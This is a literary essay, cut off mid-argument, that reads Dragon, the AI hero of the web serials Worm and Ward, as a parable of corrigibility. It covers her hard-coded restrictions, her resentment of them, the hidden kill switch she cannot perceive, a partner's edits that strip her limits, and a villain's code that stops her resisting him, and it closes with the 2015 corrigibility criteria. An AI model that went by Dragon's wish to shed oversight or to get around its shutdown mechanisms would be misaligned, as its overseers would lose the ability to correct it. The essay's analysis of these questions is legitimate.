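# Dragon in Wildbow's Worm as a parable of a shackled, corrigible AI

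## Who Dragon is and what happens to her in Worm

Dragon is a superhero in *Worm*, a web serial that John C. McCrae published as Wildbow between June 2011 and November 2013. She is also an artificial intelligence, which very few characters know. Her maker, a programmer named Andrew Richter, wrote restrictions into her code that she cannot break or edit, and he died before lifting any of them. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, call a system corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Richter tried to achieve something similar with hard rules, and the story follows the result for years after his death.

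Telling Dragon's story spoils most of *Worm*, including its ending, and a good part of the sequel. Anyone who wants to avoid spoilers may want to read the serial first.

### The serial and its readers

*Worm* is about 1.68 million words long, or roughly 7,000 pages. McCrae posted chapters every Tuesday and Saturday, with bonus chapters on Thursdays when readers had donated enough. The sequel, *Ward*, ran from November 2017 to May 2020. In October 2026, IDW Publishing announced a comic book adaptation of *Worm*, due to begin in May 2027.

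The story takes place on an alternate Earth whose history matches ours until 1982, when a golden man named Scion appears over the ocean. From then on, a small share of people who suffer severe trauma gain a superpower, in what the characters call a trigger event. Some become tinkers, who can invent technology beyond ordinary science. The Parahuman Response Team (PRT), a government agency, deals with criminals who have powers and oversees the Protectorate, an official organization of heroes. Both are losing, partly because giant monsters called Endbringers keep destroying cities. The main character is Taylor Hebert, a bullied fifteen-year-old who controls insects. She joins a gang of young villains as Skitter and later becomes a hero called Weaver.

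Taylor narrates nearly all the regular chapters. Between them McCrae placed interludes, usually in the third person, that each follow another character. He used them for several of his biggest revelations, and the fan-written Worm Wiki's article on interludes lists the revelation that Dragon is an AI as one of them. From Dragon's interlude onward, the reader knows this but Taylor does not.

*Worm* found many of its readers through a small literary movement with close ties to people who worry about AI. According to Fanlore's *Rational Fic*, many of the movement's early enthusiasts came from LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a post there on "rationalist fiction" in 2009, and a year later he began the genre's best-known example, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR). The movement's Reddit forum, r/rational, had about 26,000 subscribers in one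 saved copy of its front page. The forum's sidebar describes rational fiction as work that explores the "thoughtful behaviour of people in honest pursuit of their goals", in a world whose rules stay consistent. LessWrong's page on fiction adds that the characters solve their problems by thinking, and that the reader could have reached the same solutions.

Yudkowsky told his readers in October 2013 that he was starting *Worm*, and by December he had finished it. In HPMOR's *Author's Note, Ch. 99-101*, he recommended it because "the alleged geniuses were behaving like actual geniuses", and because characters who merely fly and hit things took second place to those with powers of thought, information or probability. In the same note he asked for donations to his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so presumably a fair number of the people he sent to *Worm* already had views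 about artificial minds. Monthly views rose from about 208,000 in June 2013 to 1.39 million in November, although the approaching finale must account for some of that. Yudkowsky did not mention Dragon in any of these recommendations. He admired how the whole cast used its powers, and readers of rational fiction seem to have agreed, since one undated list, BookWyrm's *rational fiction*, includes nearly everything Wildbow has written.

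### Andrew Richter and his program

Richter was a little-known tinker who specialised in software, above all artificial intelligence, and lived in an apartment in Deer Lake, Newfoundland. According to the Worm Wiki's article on him, he wrote and released many programs, some of which helped with research. Others disrupted criminals' computers, or emptied criminal organisations' bank accounts and gave the money to charities through intermediaries that made each donation look legitimate. So Richter was used to letting software act on its own, against people who had not consented to it, well before he built anything that could be called a person.

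Richter meant Dragon to be both an administrative tool, a master program that would help him with the rest of his work, and a trial run for his attempts to emulate a human consciousness. These purposes are in tension, because an administrator has to be dependable and stay within its job, whereas an emulated human mind, if the emulation succeeds, will have wants of its own. The wiki gives conflicting accounts of how she began. In its article on Richter, Dragon starts as the program that watched over his house and grows more complex, while in its article on Dragon, the house program is a separate piece of software.

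Richter feared how much power such a mind might gain and what it might do with it. He gave Dragon rules, limits and fail-safes to keep her from becoming too powerful or turning evil. He planned to relax these restrictions over time, as he tested her and satisfied himself about her intentions. Replying to a reader, Wildbow described a man who builds this way as "someone who expects to be alive in the coming years", with time to observe her and replace the old restrictions with softer ones.

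Wildbow has also hinted at a less flattering explanation for the limits Richter set. Powers in *Worm* come from vast alien entities, which hand them out for their own ends and restrict what each can do. In another comment, Wildbow remarked that these entities would have been badly careless to let a man create artificial intelligences without compelling him to bind them and keep them bound. The wiki concludes only that Richter's power "likely" influenced his limits. If that is right, his caution was not wholly his own, and it is harder to say how far he would have loosened the rules had he lived. Both the plan to relax the rules and the compulsion to keep them come from Wildbow's comments outside the story, and the two are hard to reconcile.

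Richter died before he could settle the matter, when the Endbringer Leviathan attacked and sank Newfoundland on 9 May 2005. According to the main Worm Wiki article on Dragon, she moved her data, the house program and half a dozen smaller programs to a backup server in Vancouver.

### A hero nobody has met

With no one left to assist, she began managing and tracking information for the PRT and working as its hacker, in return for funding. Later she designed mechanical suits, most of them four-legged and shaped like dragons, sold new technology to the PRT and earned a place in the Guild, another team of heroes. A band of mercenaries called the Dragonslayers, led by Saint, beat her three times and took a suit each time, but she reported the loss of only one. Wildbow worked out Dragon's character in an early story, written before *Worm*, in which she asks another hero for help against the Dragonslayers.

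On 9 May 2006, a year to the day after Richter's death and with Saint pressing her harder, Dragon had a trigger event. In the serial, trigger events happen to people in extreme distress, so McCrae evidently meant her distress to count. The power she gained lets her copy, understand and build on other tinkers' designs. It is useless without those designs, but her work for the heroes gave her access to plenty, and people came to regard her as the best tinker in the world. She built and runs the Birdcage, the prison for people with superpowers. She also made the foam that the PRT sprays to trap suspects, many of the Protectorate's computer systems, and the armbands that track the living and the dead when heroes and villains fight an Endbringer together.

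Dragon is an AI with an invented human identity, unlike most heroes in *Worm*, who wear costumes to hide ordinary human lives. The public believes that she is a young woman with agoraphobia who withdrew after the disaster in Newfoundland. She appears on screens with a computer-generated face, and a filter alters her voice but doesn't quite hide a Newfoundland accent. Some people suspect that mental or physical injuries led her to wire herself into her machines. The cover story is a good one because it explains why nobody has ever met her and why she never seems to be away from her equipment.

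McCrae left clues that Dragon is an AI. When Miss Militia, a hero who has not slept since she got her powers, mentions this to Dragon, Dragon replies that she does not sleep either. Later the Undersiders, Taylor's gang, break into the PRT's headquarters in Brockton Bay, and Dragon comes after them in one of her suits. Tattletale, whose talent is deduction, concludes that the suit is unmanned, but Regent detects a nervous system inside it, and Taylor senses a strange, stunted creature that appears to be the pilot. All of them are partly right, because Dragon loads herself into a biological computer inside each suit. If someone destroys the suit, she restores herself from a backup, which takes about half an hour.

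Readers learn this, and much of what they know about Richter, from the interlude usually listed as 10.5, which is told from Dragon's point of view. The interlude also shows how unlike a human being she is. In the time it takes Armsmaster, a Protectorate tinker whose real name is Colin Wallis, to send her a file, she reads every note he has made since they last spoke. She still uses Richter's old programs, but for new tasks. One searches the web and people's email for dangerous material, such as the secret identities of heroes, and can find a person in seconds where there are enough cameras. The program that once ran Richter's house now monitors the prisoners in the Birdcage. Dragon, whom everybody takes for a shut-in, operates all of this alone, and very few governments could match it.

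Richter designed Dragon to be capable of love, though at this point she does not recognise it when she feels it. She resents her restrictions and compares what Richter did to a father deliberately crippling his newborn child. In a passage quoted at the top of the wiki's article, she craves the chance to grow again and also wants Colin's company. She sees him as ambitious and restricted, like her, but she cannot tell him exactly how she hopes to get past her limits. Even so, she says that "a sea cucumber's closer to being human than I am", and she regards her own human manner as emulation.

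The other characters still don't know this. Six arcs later, for example, Taylor works out almost correctly how Dragon's power operates. She thinks Dragon takes other tinkers' designs and produces variations on them, using her own ability or perhaps artificial intelligence. Taylor considers AI only as a tool Dragon might use.

### Partnership, destruction and return

Colin is the exception. After a killer called Mannequin maims him, Dragon saves his life with prosthetics based on plans she had drawn up for a body of her own. He takes a new name, Defiant, and they leave to hunt Mannequin's associates, a travelling band of murderers called the Slaughterhouse Nine. She tells him what she is, and they become a couple. She trusts him enough to let him edit her code, even though the edits damage her. According to the wiki, she also makes him kinder and less self-centred. When Taylor gives herself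 up and becomes Weaver, Dragon gives her the benefit of the doubt and becomes something of a mother to her, ferrying her in a craft that comes to be called the *Dragonfly*.

This lasts about two years. The Nine then return with an army of clones, and Dragon coordinates the campaign against them. The campaign goes wrong in a chapter told from Saint's point of view, which McCrae posted on 25 July 2013 and Worm Wiki summarises in *Interlude 26 (Donation Bonus 1)*. Saint has been watching Dragon and realises that she is tracking him down. He uses Ascalon, a kill switch that Richter had made and hidden from her, and the Dragonslayers take over her role during the fighting.

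Soon afterwards Scion turns on humanity, and billions of people die. During the catastrophe Teacher, a villain once held in Dragon's prison, brings her back and adds code that stops her from opposing him. She fights on the losing side of one more battle, against Taylor, who by then has taken control of thousands of other people's powers to defeat Scion. Taylor fears for a while that she has killed Dragon, who is only pretending to be dead.

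After the war, Dragon and Defiant settle in a new community of survivors and help it build its industry, while he keeps working on her restrictions and on Teacher's addition. Defiant gives her a full name, Tess Theresa Richter. "Tess" stands for "test", because she was the third, and Richter is her maker's surname, which makes her his daughter.

In *Ward*, Dragon returns to service as a hero because of unrest in the survivors' main city. She tells Victoria Dallon, the sequel's narrator, that people are watching her too closely for her to help quietly, and that sending in her machines would only frighten the public. After Teacher makes a bid for power, she has to reveal to the Wardens, the leading heroes of the time, that she is an AI. The wiki quotes one character who is wary of anything so big that comes from powers, but is willing to call Dragon a heroine because of what she has done.

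Parahumans' *Infrared* (2020), a late chapter, returns to her point of view during a battle with giants called Titans, as she scans for weak points. Soon an enemy compromises her communications, and hostile machine matter reaches one of her craft. She panics and shuts down every system she considers non-critical, including the heroes' mission control and the portals they travel by, and Defiant has to fly her machines for her. She recovers and fights on, and in the epilogue she is investigating a teenage tinker's secret project.

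## The restrictions and what each one costs

The Worm Wiki article on Dragon lists her restrictions, mostly from interlude 10.5. It doesn't explain them one by one, so the danger behind each is partly a guess based on what the rule blocks.

### Obeying the authorities

Dragon must obey the authorities even when she disagrees with them. Richter presumably feared an AI that would decide it knew better than courts and governments and act on that opinion. He held her to a stricter standard than himself, since his own programs robbed criminals without court approval.

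This rule most visibly harms Paige Mcabee, a singer who performs as Canary. Her singing leaves listeners open to suggestion, and she can't tell who is still under its influence. According to the Worm Wiki article on her, an ex-boyfriend who had cheated on her and left claimed that he deserved half her earnings. She told him to go fuck himself. He was still under the influence of her singing, took the words literally and maimed himself. The court sentenced her to life in the Birdcage after trying her in heavy restraints that kept her from speaking. Her lawyer sometimes took days to answer an email, and the feathers in her hair reminded people of the Simurgh, an Endbringer that manipulates minds and had recently attacked Australia.

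Dragon receives Canary there. She calls the injury a reckless accident, tells Canary "you don't deserve to be here", and says she wrote to the judge, the district attorney and the governor to say so. She locks her up anyway: "Whatever my feelings, I can't let you go." This conversation takes place in interlude 6, well before the reader learns what Dragon is, so at first it sounds like a decent officer's apology. After interlude 10.5, it's clear that Dragon was literally unable to release her.

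Dragon used the leeway the rule left her to put Canary in the cell block run by Lustrum, an extreme feminist who protects the women under her. She chose it partly because it was farthest from a hole that male prisoners had opened into the women's half. The choice mattered after Lung, a villain who arrived on the same transport, marched into the women's side and killed or maimed several prisoners. When the cell block leaders called Canary in for questioning about him, Lustrum stood up for her.

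Dragon also put Canary on a list of candidates for release as soon as anyone raised the subject, and Defiant used that list in the negotiations that freed prisoners to fight Scion. Canary's voice was indispensable in that fight, because Taylor used her song to reach her army after losing the use of language and direct control of most of them. Canary's sentence therefore nearly harmed far more people than Canary herself. An AI that must defer to the courts repeats their mistakes and can at most soften the effects.

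The law may not have required Dragon to imprison Canary. In the forum discussion *Wormverse ideas, recs, and fic discussion thread 1*, one reader recalls that Canary's judge more or less admitted to exceeding the sentencing guidelines. If that memory is right, the judge's order conflicted with the law, and Dragon followed the order. A duty to obey lawful authorities doesn't settle what to do when those authorities depart from the law.

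Dragon herself gives a worse example. If a despot seized control of the American government, she would have to obey him and enforce his rules, however ruthless. He could use her prison and her surveillance programs. Human police officers given such orders might delay, leak them or resign. Dragon could write letters, as she did for Canary, but she would still have to carry out the orders. A rule that guards against a rogue AI also gives more power to whoever controls the government, and this effect grows as the AI becomes more capable.

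In the comments on *Exploding Canon (Worm SI)*, a piece of fan fiction, one reader asks whether Dragon must follow a warlord's laws on his own soil, and whether, after a coup, she would refuse the new rulers until some internal measure counts them as legitimate. The despot example suggests that how a ruler took power doesn't matter to her code once he has firm control, but it doesn't show whom she must obey while two sides are still fighting over the capital. The reader also recalls that Dragon's rules bar her from installing spyware on people's computers, but not from taking over spyware that somebody else has installed. In that case the rule bans one act but does little to prevent the harm, and a clever mind has every reason to look for the gap.

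### Putting human lives first

Richter also required Dragon to put human lives ahead of her own. Without this rule, an AI that valued its survival might let people die to protect itself. Obeying it often does her little harm, because losing a suit means losing half an hour and whatever she hadn't yet backed up, while a human hero in the same fight would risk dying. When Leviathan attacks Brockton Bay, she fires all her missiles at him, grabs hold of him and burns his face while he claws through her armor. Then she ejects in a smaller suit, and the large one explodes around him.

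The rule ranks human lives above Dragon's life, but not above her orders, so it offers no protection from the despot. Wildbow said in a comment that a separate limit authorizes Dragon to kill only targets above a certain threat level. Someone has to set that level, and a despot could presumably set it to suit himself. Worm Wiki lists no exception to the rule for people who attack her. Read strictly, the rule requires her to value the Dragonslayers' lives above her own while they try to destroy her.

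### One Dragon, working alone

Dragon may not split herself into several AIs. If she discovers another active version of herself, she must shut down at once. The rule guards against an AI that multiplies until nobody can contain it. Taken literally, though, it could leave no Dragon running, because two copies would run the same code and both would shut down if they discovered each other.

Perhaps to avoid this, Richter made her check for other versions of herself every time she starts up, and she can do nothing else until she is sure she is the only one. This makes every return from backup slower still. The check could be especially awkward if a suit has merely lost contact, because the Dragon inside it might still be awake. It has no stated exception for emergencies, so it can hold her back while people are dying, even though another of her rules puts their lives ahead of her own.

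Saint learned to exploit Dragon's reliance on backups. In a passage from *Ward* quoted on Worm Wiki, he shuts off her connection to her satellites, hampers whatever machine she is using, kills her and blocks her final upload. She then revives from a backup that is hours old, and because no second copy was watching from elsewhere, she doesn't know what he did or how he beat her.

Richter also barred Dragon from creating other AIs, so she can't get around the limit on copies by building subordinates. Nor can she build assembly lines or any other automated means of making devices. Without these bans, an AI that couldn't copy itself could still design lesser minds to work for it, or a factory that made thousands of weapons. But the bans also hurt everyone the heroes protect, because the best tinker in the world can't mass-produce her inventions. Until Defiant finds a workaround, she can't make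 even a simple AI to pilot her craft.

The limits of these bans are unclear. Dragon may not upgrade existing AIs, but she may modify Richter's programs to a degree, as she did with the one that ran his house. It's hard to say where a modification becomes an upgrade. She also designed a 3D printer for the heroes' headquarters in Brockton Bay and used it to make the prosthetics that saved Armsmaster. Most people would call a 3D printer an automated way of making devices. Maybe the ban covers only machinery that runs without her, or maybe she found another loophole.

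Finally, Richter capped the speed of Dragon's thinking far below what she could reach. A mind running at full speed might plan and act before its maker noticed. Even with the cap, she thinks much faster than a human, as her reading of Armsmaster's notes shows, so the cap alone would be a mild handicap. The other restrictions make it more serious because she can't compensate by copying herself or using artificial assistants. She has to do all her jobs at one fixed pace, and she also has to fight when an Endbringer attacks.

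### Nobody left to ask

Dragon can't edit her own programming to remove a restriction, including this one. Otherwise she could remove any other restriction she objected to. She also may not ask anyone except Richter to make changes, presumably because an AI that can't rewrite itself might persuade a sympathetic human to do it. If anyone else tries to change her programming, she has to fight them, which should stop a criminal from turning her into a weapon.

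All of this makes sense while Richter is alive. He can watch how she behaves, she can tell him which rules cause trouble, and he can change them. Once he is dead, the only person she may ask is gone, and the rules name no successor and have no expiry date. When a trust's only trustee dies, a court can appoint a new one, but it isn't obvious that a court could help Dragon. If a government ordered her to accept new code, one rule would require her to submit and another to resist, and Worm Wiki gives no order of precedence.

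The ban on asking also explains why she is so guarded with Colin. He has to work out for himself that she wants help and offer it unasked, and then she has to fight him.

### Dragon's two complaints

Dragon compares Richter to a father who cripples and sterilizes his newborn child. The comparison fits the rules closely, since the ban on reproducing matches the sterilization and the cap on her thinking matches one of the injuries. It also fits the timing, because Richter acted before she had done anything wrong and before she could object. It is weaker in other respects. Parents know roughly what a baby can grow into, but Richter had no such experience to draw on. He also meant to relax the restrictions, whereas no one cripples a child intending to reverse it. But he put nothing in her code to carry out that intention, so for Dragon the result has been much the same as if he had never had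 it.

Her other complaint is that she is compelled to put human lives first. She is willing to make the sacrifices, but she believes that a good deed isn't good if the person has no choice about it.

Dragon's willingness to sacrifice herself makes this harder to accept. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do even when they could not have done otherwise. Suppose a man is ready to force his neighbor to rescue a drowning child, but she dives in before he does anything. She had no real alternative, but she deserves the credit because the threat played no part in what she did. Dragon has a point if Richter's rule produces the sacrifice whatever she wants, but if it operates only when she would otherwise save herself, her sacrifices are as good as anyone's.

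Nobody watching Dragon could tell which of these is true, and perhaps she can't either. That suggests a better version of her complaint, which should have worried Richter. His plan to loosen the rules depended on judging her intentions, but a sacrifice she can't refuse is no evidence of them. He could learn about them only from what she did when the rules left her free to choose. Her letters on Canary's behalf are good evidence, since she had no apparent obligation to write them. Saving Armsmaster's life is weaker evidence, because the duty to put human lives first may have required it.

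One commenter on *Exploding Canon (Worm SI)* thinks the obedience rule is only really needed to clear Dragon of guilt over Canary, since a human hero in her place could feel guilty, jail Canary anyway and be more open to criticism from fans. But if compulsion removes the blame for jailing Canary, by Dragon's reasoning it also removes the credit for her forced sacrifices. Her apology to Canary suggests she doesn't feel entirely excused.

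### What Richter could have known

Richter had to choose Dragon's rules before he could study her character, because once she existed, a dangerous mind might already have been beyond his control. Rules that were too strict would frustrate her and make her less useful, but he could relax them later, whereas he might never get the chance to tighten rules that were too loose. It was reasonable to start strict, provided that someone would be around to relax the rules.

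Richter might instead have tried to make Dragon good and then trusted her. A commenter in the same discussion points out that he could be confident a program would follow the rules he put into it, but he didn't know exactly what a good person is, and a mistaken definition might backfire in unusual cases. Another commenter doubts that he could be confident even of simple rules. Suppose he writes code that makes Dragon feel bad about killing, and it passes all his tests. If the feeling is stored as a number that can't go below zero, an actual killing might push it past that limit, so that it wraps around to its maximum and leaves her ecstatic. A programmer replies that there are methods for dealing with bugs, and that it is harder to specify what the program should do, especially when the concepts come from the humanities.

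Richter's limits on copies and speed cover things a programmer can define and measure, and they mostly do what he wanted. The obedience rule let him avoid defining good conduct by leaving that to the government. As a result, Dragon had to help imprison Canary, and she would have to obey a despot who took power.

Richter's other programs lend his fears some support. The Worm Wiki article on him quotes Saint's interlude, in which the Dragonslayers stop a "manhunter program" that had been going rogue. Another program, which robbed criminals, kept running after Richter's death and funded the Dragonslayers until someone else stopped it. This is Saint's account, and he is not a neutral judge of Richter's work. But if two much simpler programs went wrong without supervision, Richter had good reason to be careful with Dragon.

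His failure to plan for his own death is harder to defend, given that Endbringers regularly destroy cities in his world. He could have named a second person for her to ask, or let some of the rules lapse after years of good behavior. Neither would have been safe, since a successor can be careless or corrupt, and a patient AI could behave well until the rules lapsed. But he seems to have made no such arrangement, and the one safeguard that remained after his death was a program for destroying her.

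## The kill switch and the attempts to remove the restrictions

### A weapon Dragon can't see

Richter called his last safeguard Iron Maiden. According to Worm Wiki, the program corrupts Dragon's code beyond recognition, along with all her backups and networks. It has to corrupt the backups because she restores herself from one whenever someone destroys one of her suits. The wiki describes no milder setting that would let the program's holder pause her or reverse a single change.

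Richter also programmed Dragon to be unaware of Iron Maiden and to ignore any evidence of it, which the wiki calls a blind spot. He presumably reasoned that if a mind as quick as hers knew about the weapon, it would hide a backup somewhere safe or get to the weapon's owner first. None of her other restrictions clearly forbids either action.

But because Dragon couldn't know about Iron Maiden, she couldn't help keep it out of the wrong hands. If a stranger took it, she couldn't report the theft, warn the Protectorate or ask a friend to look into it. Richter could guard the program himself while he was alive, but nobody guarded it after he died.

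### How Saint got it

The chapter told from Saint's point of view flashes back to him scavenging with other divers in drowned Newfoundland. They recover equipment from one of Richter's laboratories, according to Worm Wiki's summary. It includes a recorded message in which Richter explains that he creates artificial minds and has come to fear them. As his only provision for his own death, he leaves whoever finds the message the means to track the minds and shut them down.

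Saint renamed the program Ascalon, after the weapon Saint George uses to kill the dragon in legend. Saint had no gift for programming, so he got the ability to read Dragon's code from Teacher, a villain whose power gives people technical skills and leaves them easier to control. Teacher was therefore involved with Richter's safeguard long before he altered Dragon herself.

According to *Last* (2020), a chapter of *Ward* told from Defiant's point of view, Saint dismantled the three suits he took from Dragon and used their technology to build power armor for his team. One Dragonslayer wore a human-sized version of a wrecked model called the Pythios, with a rotating wheel on its back, according to Worm Wiki. The thefts embarrassed Dragon. When she warns the Undersiders not to steal a young hero's equipment, Tattletale brings up a team of mercenaries who use somebody else's inventions, and Dragon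 doesn't answer.

After Saint's raids, Dragon could not remember how he had won. The blind spot may also have handicapped her, because she would have ignored any traces he left if he used something connected with Iron Maiden to find or follow her.

Saint wanted to protect the world from what he saw as a dangerous machine, but his pursuit of Dragon helped bring on her trigger event, which, according to Worm Wiki, vastly increased her capabilities. In his notes on tinkers, Wildbow places her among those who can switch specialties and change over time, whereas an ordinary tinker keeps to one field. Richter had no rule for Dragon gaining a superpower from an outside source.

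Her progress after that was uneven. The Azazel, a suit she and Defiant spent two weeks building to fight the Slaughterhouse Nine, was her first original design in four years.

### Saint's reasons

Saint had Richter's warning that these minds were dangerous, and his team's trouble with the manhunter program seemed to confirm it. Even Defiant, who despises him, acknowledges in *Last* that Saint spent years studying artificial intelligence and arming himself against it.

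Saint also knew that Dragon's restrictions were coming off. Richter, the only expert on her mind, had thought she needed them. Her partner, who was in love with her, was removing them one at a time with no one to check his work. By the time the Nine returned, she no longer had to obey the authorities. Saint could reasonably doubt that she would keep behaving well without the restrictions.

Ascalon might not work forever, either. Defiant could stumble on Dragon's blind spot while editing her code. Dragon couldn't perceive the program, but she could still find Saint, arrest him and seize his equipment without ever understanding what it was. When Saint saw that she was tracking him down, he had to use Ascalon soon or risk losing the only means anyone had of stopping her.

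Saint's argument is serious, but it would be more persuasive if he had acted on it at another time. He left Dragon running for years while he was safe, and killed her when she came close to catching him. Her hunt for him was no sign that she had gone rogue, since he had stolen three of her suits and worked as a mercenary, and any hero would have wanted to arrest him.

Saint's treatment of the bank-robbing program that had funded the Dragonslayers also counts against him. Worm Wiki quotes a passage from his chapter in which they shut the program down, "but only because it was useless", after somebody else had already stopped it from working. If he had thought that no AI should run unsupervised, he would have shut it down while it was still bringing in money.

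Saint could also have learned from Dragon's conduct, which few people were better placed to observe. Defiant had freed her from the authorities about two years before, and she had gone on working as a hero, without seizing anything or taking revenge. Those two years couldn't prove that she would always be safe, but they were much better evidence than her earlier, forced obedience.

A girl who can calculate the odds of future events had warned that Jack Slash, the leader of the Nine, would set off the end of the world. Saint knew this, and knew the heroes were trying to stop Jack, when he shut Dragon down in the middle of their campaign. His small team then took over work that had required Dragon's speed of thought.

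The heroes had long known how much they relied on Dragon. In an interlude from arc 20, quoted by Worm Wiki, someone at the PRT worries that nobody could maintain what she had built for the agency if she left. Saint removed her without notice, when the heroes most needed her.

Dragon might not have prevented the catastrophe that Jack set off. Wildbow has said that Saint's takeover improved the odds in one respect. According to Worm Wiki, Saint contacted Lisette, who could have asked Scion to leave if she had reached him in time, and Dragon wouldn't have thought to contact her. Lisette didn't reach him in time, but the attempt makes it harder to blame Saint for the disaster as a whole. He can still be blamed for gambling on the takeover, because he had no way of knowing that his team would do anything better than Dragon did.

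### Defiant's trades

Defiant had the opposite aim, but Richter's code required Dragon to fight him as an intruder too. Worm Wiki lists what she lost through several of his edits but doesn't explain how he got around that requirement.

Defiant began with workarounds. One let Dragon make simple AIs to pilot her craft, although the ban on reproducing still severely limited her. Even these early edits had side effects. In an interlude from arc 16, Dragon misses a message from Panacea, a healer imprisoned in the Birdcage, and the wiki lists Defiant's changes as one of several causes. Dragon is the prison's only warden, so inmates with something urgent to report have no other guard to tell. Defiant and Dragon had accepted a risk to Dragon, but the edits also contributed to a problem for a prisoner who knew nothing about that risk.

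The first big change freed Dragon from having to obey the authorities, so she would no longer have to enforce a despot's orders or lock up someone else like Canary. It also took away her speech and much of her motor control, a severe injury for someone the world knew only as a face and a voice on a screen. The PRT's worry that she might leave dates from the same part of the story, which makes sense because the agency had no need to plan for her resignation while she had to follow orders.

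Defiant then restored the speech she had lost in the earlier trade for freedom, but the repair removed the guarantee that her backups would load. Until then she had been practically immortal. Now losing any suit might kill her, as it would a human hero, and Saint's old method of killing her and blocking the upload became much more dangerous.

Another edit let her harm humans at will, the change Richter and Saint would have feared most. She lost some of her long-term memory and some of her ability to multitask as a result. Multitasking was a large part of her value as a hero, so the people who depended on her work were worse off too.

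The wiki doesn't say why the edits did so much harm. Richter may have deliberately tangled the rules up with the rest of Dragon's mind so that criminals couldn't easily remove them. Defiant may also have only partly understood the mind he was editing. He was a brilliant engineer, but his talent was for fitting technology together efficiently, while Richter's was for making minds. Although Defiant loved Dragon and had her trust, he couldn't change her safely.

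### Teacher's turn

When Teacher revived Dragon after her death, he added what Worm Wiki calls a virus so that she couldn't oppose him. Her old rule about fighting intruders could hardly protect her while she wasn't running, and he presumably finished before she woke.

By this point four men had held some form of control over Dragon. Richter meant to be the only one, and his design made sense if he was, because he would know when to use the kill switch and when to relax a rule. But Iron Maiden didn't test its holder's judgment, so it worked as well for a mercenary who feared arrest as it would have for Richter. Anyone with enough skill and access could edit her code, whether to free her or to own her. Only one rule distinguished between people, and it accepted only Richter, who was dead, so it treated Defiant the same as Teacher. It hindered Defiant more, because he had to work on her while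 she was awake.

Stronger security on Dragon's code might have kept Teacher out, but it would also have kept Defiant out. To let Defiant in but not Teacher, Richter would have needed either a rule about who deserved to control Dragon or enough trust in her to let her decide.

Teacher's hold on Dragon also shows how little it takes to misuse a mind like hers. It was enough that she couldn't act against him. He didn't need to make her cruel or change what she cared about. She could go on rescuing people and building towns, as she did with Defiant after the war, and he would still be safe from the world's best tinker.

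### Pandora

Dragon can't oppose Teacher, so Defiant uses an older version of her to undo what Teacher added to her code. In the epilogue chapter where Defiant gives Dragon a full name, he has made this version, called Pandora, from a backup that predates his removal of Dragon's restrictions. Pandora can oppose Teacher, probably because he never touched the backup. She attacks Dragon and overwrites some of her code, and when the two merge, Teacher's addition is gone.

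The remedy was frightening. Pandora dated from when Richter's rules were still in force, and one of them would have shut her down if she discovered another active Dragon, though Defiant had modified her and had probably dealt with this. She was also a person of sorts, with her own wishes. The wiki quotes an exchange between her and Dragon that includes the line "I forgot how much I disliked the me of yesteryear." One of them says that she only wanted to be free, then realises she wants more.

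The merger altered some of Dragon's safeguards, perhaps all of them, so it's hard to say exactly which of Richter's rules still bound her afterwards, or whether she got back everything she had traded away. Pandora's existence also suggests that Ascalon did less than Richter intended. He designed it to ruin every backup, yet Defiant had an old one to work from, and Teacher found enough of Dragon to revive.

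### What still holds her back in Ward

By the sequel, several of Dragon's old limits seem to be gone. Richter had forbidden her to create other minds, but in Parahumans' *Infrared* she leaves a phone call to a "child system" because she considers it capable, and in *Last* several of her AIs take over for one of Defiant's ships. In *Infrared* she also pilots four ships while her humanoid body waits in the heroes' lobby.

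The constraints that remain come mostly from people watching her closely and from her worry about how she looks to them. Once the heroes know what she is, she finds it harder to stand in a room with them than when she was lying about it. Everyone else is slumped with exhaustion. If she pretends to be tired, they may think her deceptive, and if she stands up straight, she may seem aloof. While she thinks about the fighting elsewhere, she stands so still that someone could take her for a statue, so she shifts her weight and smiles at a young hero.

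Defiant could remove rules from Dragon's code, but she still depends on equipment that an enemy can cut off, and Saint still knows what he learned about her. In *Dying*, Saint is working on the computer systems at Teacher's base and has noticed that hackers got in through his own equipment. When the heroes attack that base, Dragon has only the satellites she deployed after coming through the portal. A character quoted by Worm Wiki points out that the Dragonslayers used this dependence against her years ago and that Teacher has now used it again.

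A later enemy, the Machine Army, threatens to take control of Dragon much as Teacher did. It is a network of machines that absorbs any technology it captures and shares the improvements with every unit. Defiant tells her that nobody can break her security by brute force. She isn't so sure, and she has agreed with the Wardens to stay away from the machines except as a last resort. Richter had made sure that she couldn't take precautions against Iron Maiden, but she can see this danger, limit herself, and discuss the limit with people she trusts. The arrangement isn't perfect, and the machines eventually reach one of her craft.

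Dragon turns to Saint for help against the machines. He is in a cell by then, and she watches him through a camera while she and another hero talk about putting grudges aside. By *Last*, she has given him access to his home computer so he can look up ways to disrupt the machines' signals. Defiant still thinks Saint is petty and stupid, but Saint knows a great deal about fighting artificial intelligence, and he is finally using that knowledge against machines that are trying to overrun everyone.

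Defiant now calls Dragon Mrs. Wallis, and part of his brain is technology that came from her, so each of them has let the other alter how they think. He doesn't want to go through with the heroes' last plan because he believes it will kill them both and he wants more time with her. She reminds him of the children they knew in their settlement and says, "We do this for them." According to Worm Wiki, after the battle she begins to shut down and wipe her own systems as her part of the plan.

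## Whether Dragon is corrigible, and how readers judge her case

### What corrigibility requires

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggested the word "corrigible" in 2014 for an AI that lets people correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) made it a technical term by defining it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the paper, had recommended *Worm* to his readers a little over a year earlier.

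The problem they describe comes from having goals. An agent that wants something will usually get more of it if it goes on wanting it, so it has a reason to stop people from changing its goals or switching it off. This is true even if it fully understands that its makers meant to give it different goals. Makers often need to change something. For example, they might reward a chatbot for answers that users like and find out after release that it flatters everyone.

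They define a corrigible agent as one that "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", and they set four minimum conditions. The agent must tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure breaks, it should tend to repair it, or at least tell them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems, so anything it creates must be corrigible too.

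### Dragon against the four conditions

While Richter was alive, Dragon probably met the condition about accepting changes, since he could rewrite her however he liked. After he died, she could not accept corrections from anyone, and she had to fight even the edits she wanted Colin to make.

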